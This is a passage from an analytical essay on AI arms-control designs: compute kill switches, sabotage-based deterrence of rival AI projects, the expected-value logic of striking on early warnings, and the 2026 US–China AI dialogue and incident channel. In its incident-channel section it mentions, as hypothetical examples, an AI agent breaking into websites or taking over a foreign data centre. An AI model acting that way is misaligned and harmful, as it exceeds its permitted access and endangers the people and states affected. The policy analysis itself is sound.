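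Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A false alarm like the one in 1979 could lead one country to destroy the other's computing power by mistake. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer, although hackers might still find it.

The authors admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages. The early stages would be worth having even if the last one never came, because a private query and a deadline for answering it don't require a ban on large training runs.

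### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can stop it from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres.

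The main attraction of this design is that it needs no treaty or inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the threat largely exists already and want governments to make it more stable. Governments could explain which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspections so that rivals don't attack by mistake.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until everyone can see that it has been attacked, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is still uncertain. AI also progresses gradually, so it is hard to say which training run crosses the threshold for sabotage. A clearer public threshold would help, but it would encourage developers to work just short of it.

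Sabotage may also only delay a project. The owner can repair the site, continue elsewhere from a saved copy or hide the next project better. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Supporters of sabotage can reply that even a short delay gives diplomats time, and that a country expecting repeated sabotage may not think the project is worth pursuing.

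The strongest worry is that early warning will prompt an attack. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of stopping a forbidden run and does the attacker 30 units of harm, mainly through the risk of war. If the run would do the attacker 100 units of harm, a strike is worthwhile only when the alarm is at least 37.5% likely to be true. The alarm in the earlier example, which had a one-in-four chance of being true, would not justify a strike. But if leaders fear permanent domination and put the harm from the run at 1,000 units, the threshold falls to just under 4%, and they might attack because of an alarm that is probably false.

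Early warning also leaves time to check whether the suspected run is real. With a possible loss of 1,000 and a one-in-four chance that the run is real, striking immediately is worth 0.25 × 800 − 30 = 170. Waiting for an inspection and striking only if it confirms the run is worth 0.25 × (800 − 30) = 192.5. Waiting remains better as long as the later strike has more than a 71% chance of success. A warning two months before the run ends could leave enough time for that, but a warning two days before would not. Early warning therefore makes an attack possible but reduces the pressure to attack quickly, provided that the suspect admits inspectors and can't move the project in the meantime.

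A monitor's findings can come shortly before a war, as they did in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors, and Israel attacked the next day. American air strikes followed nine days later. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding probably didn't cause the attack, though it may have made the attack easier to justify. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and outsiders lost much of their view of what remained of its nuclear program. An AI monitor could lose its access in the same way if states used its reports to choose targets.

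Sabotage is the worst of the three designs at using an uncertain warning, because its first response is secret and hostile. Adding private queries and inspections would greatly improve the design, but it would then depend on much of the cooperation that sabotage was meant to do without.

### What the United States and China have agreed

None of these designs was in force by early December 2026. The closest thing was a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China announced after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

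*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing their dialogue and communication channel in almost the same words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and referred to "AI incidents". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

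Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They held a first session in September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, however, describes the November talks as the first. It adds that Bessent wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

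On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

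It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI that month, and the governments may count this as the exchange. But these accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session led by Bessent and He, or say that the incident channel had opened.

The channel doesn't appear to cover compute movements. Neither announcement mentions chips, data centres or training runs. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the governments had not set a starting date, defined an incident or said what information they would share. The governments could still include compute, but public discussion has been about accidents and attacks.

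In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group gives an example of an incident for the channel: an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that took over a foreign data centre might also qualify, but 12,000 missing chips probably wouldn't, because they haven't yet harmed anyone.

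Triolo thinks both countries first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The countries would then have to agree on when to notify each other and provide technical staff to do it. Reporting compute movements would require the same steps, but many chip owners aren't AI developers, so the laws would have to cover them too.

Export controls are a further obstacle. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries, and two Chinese ministries objected. If American officials asked about missing chips, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect them of trying to catch smugglers rather than prevent a dangerous training run. Chinese officials would be more likely to answer if the United States promised not to use their answers to enforce export controls, but American officials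 would find that promise hard to make.

The two governments could still use the channel for private queries without a new treaty. They would need to agree that either may ask about an unexplained movement, that the other will answer within a few days, and that neither will publish the exchange while still checking the facts.
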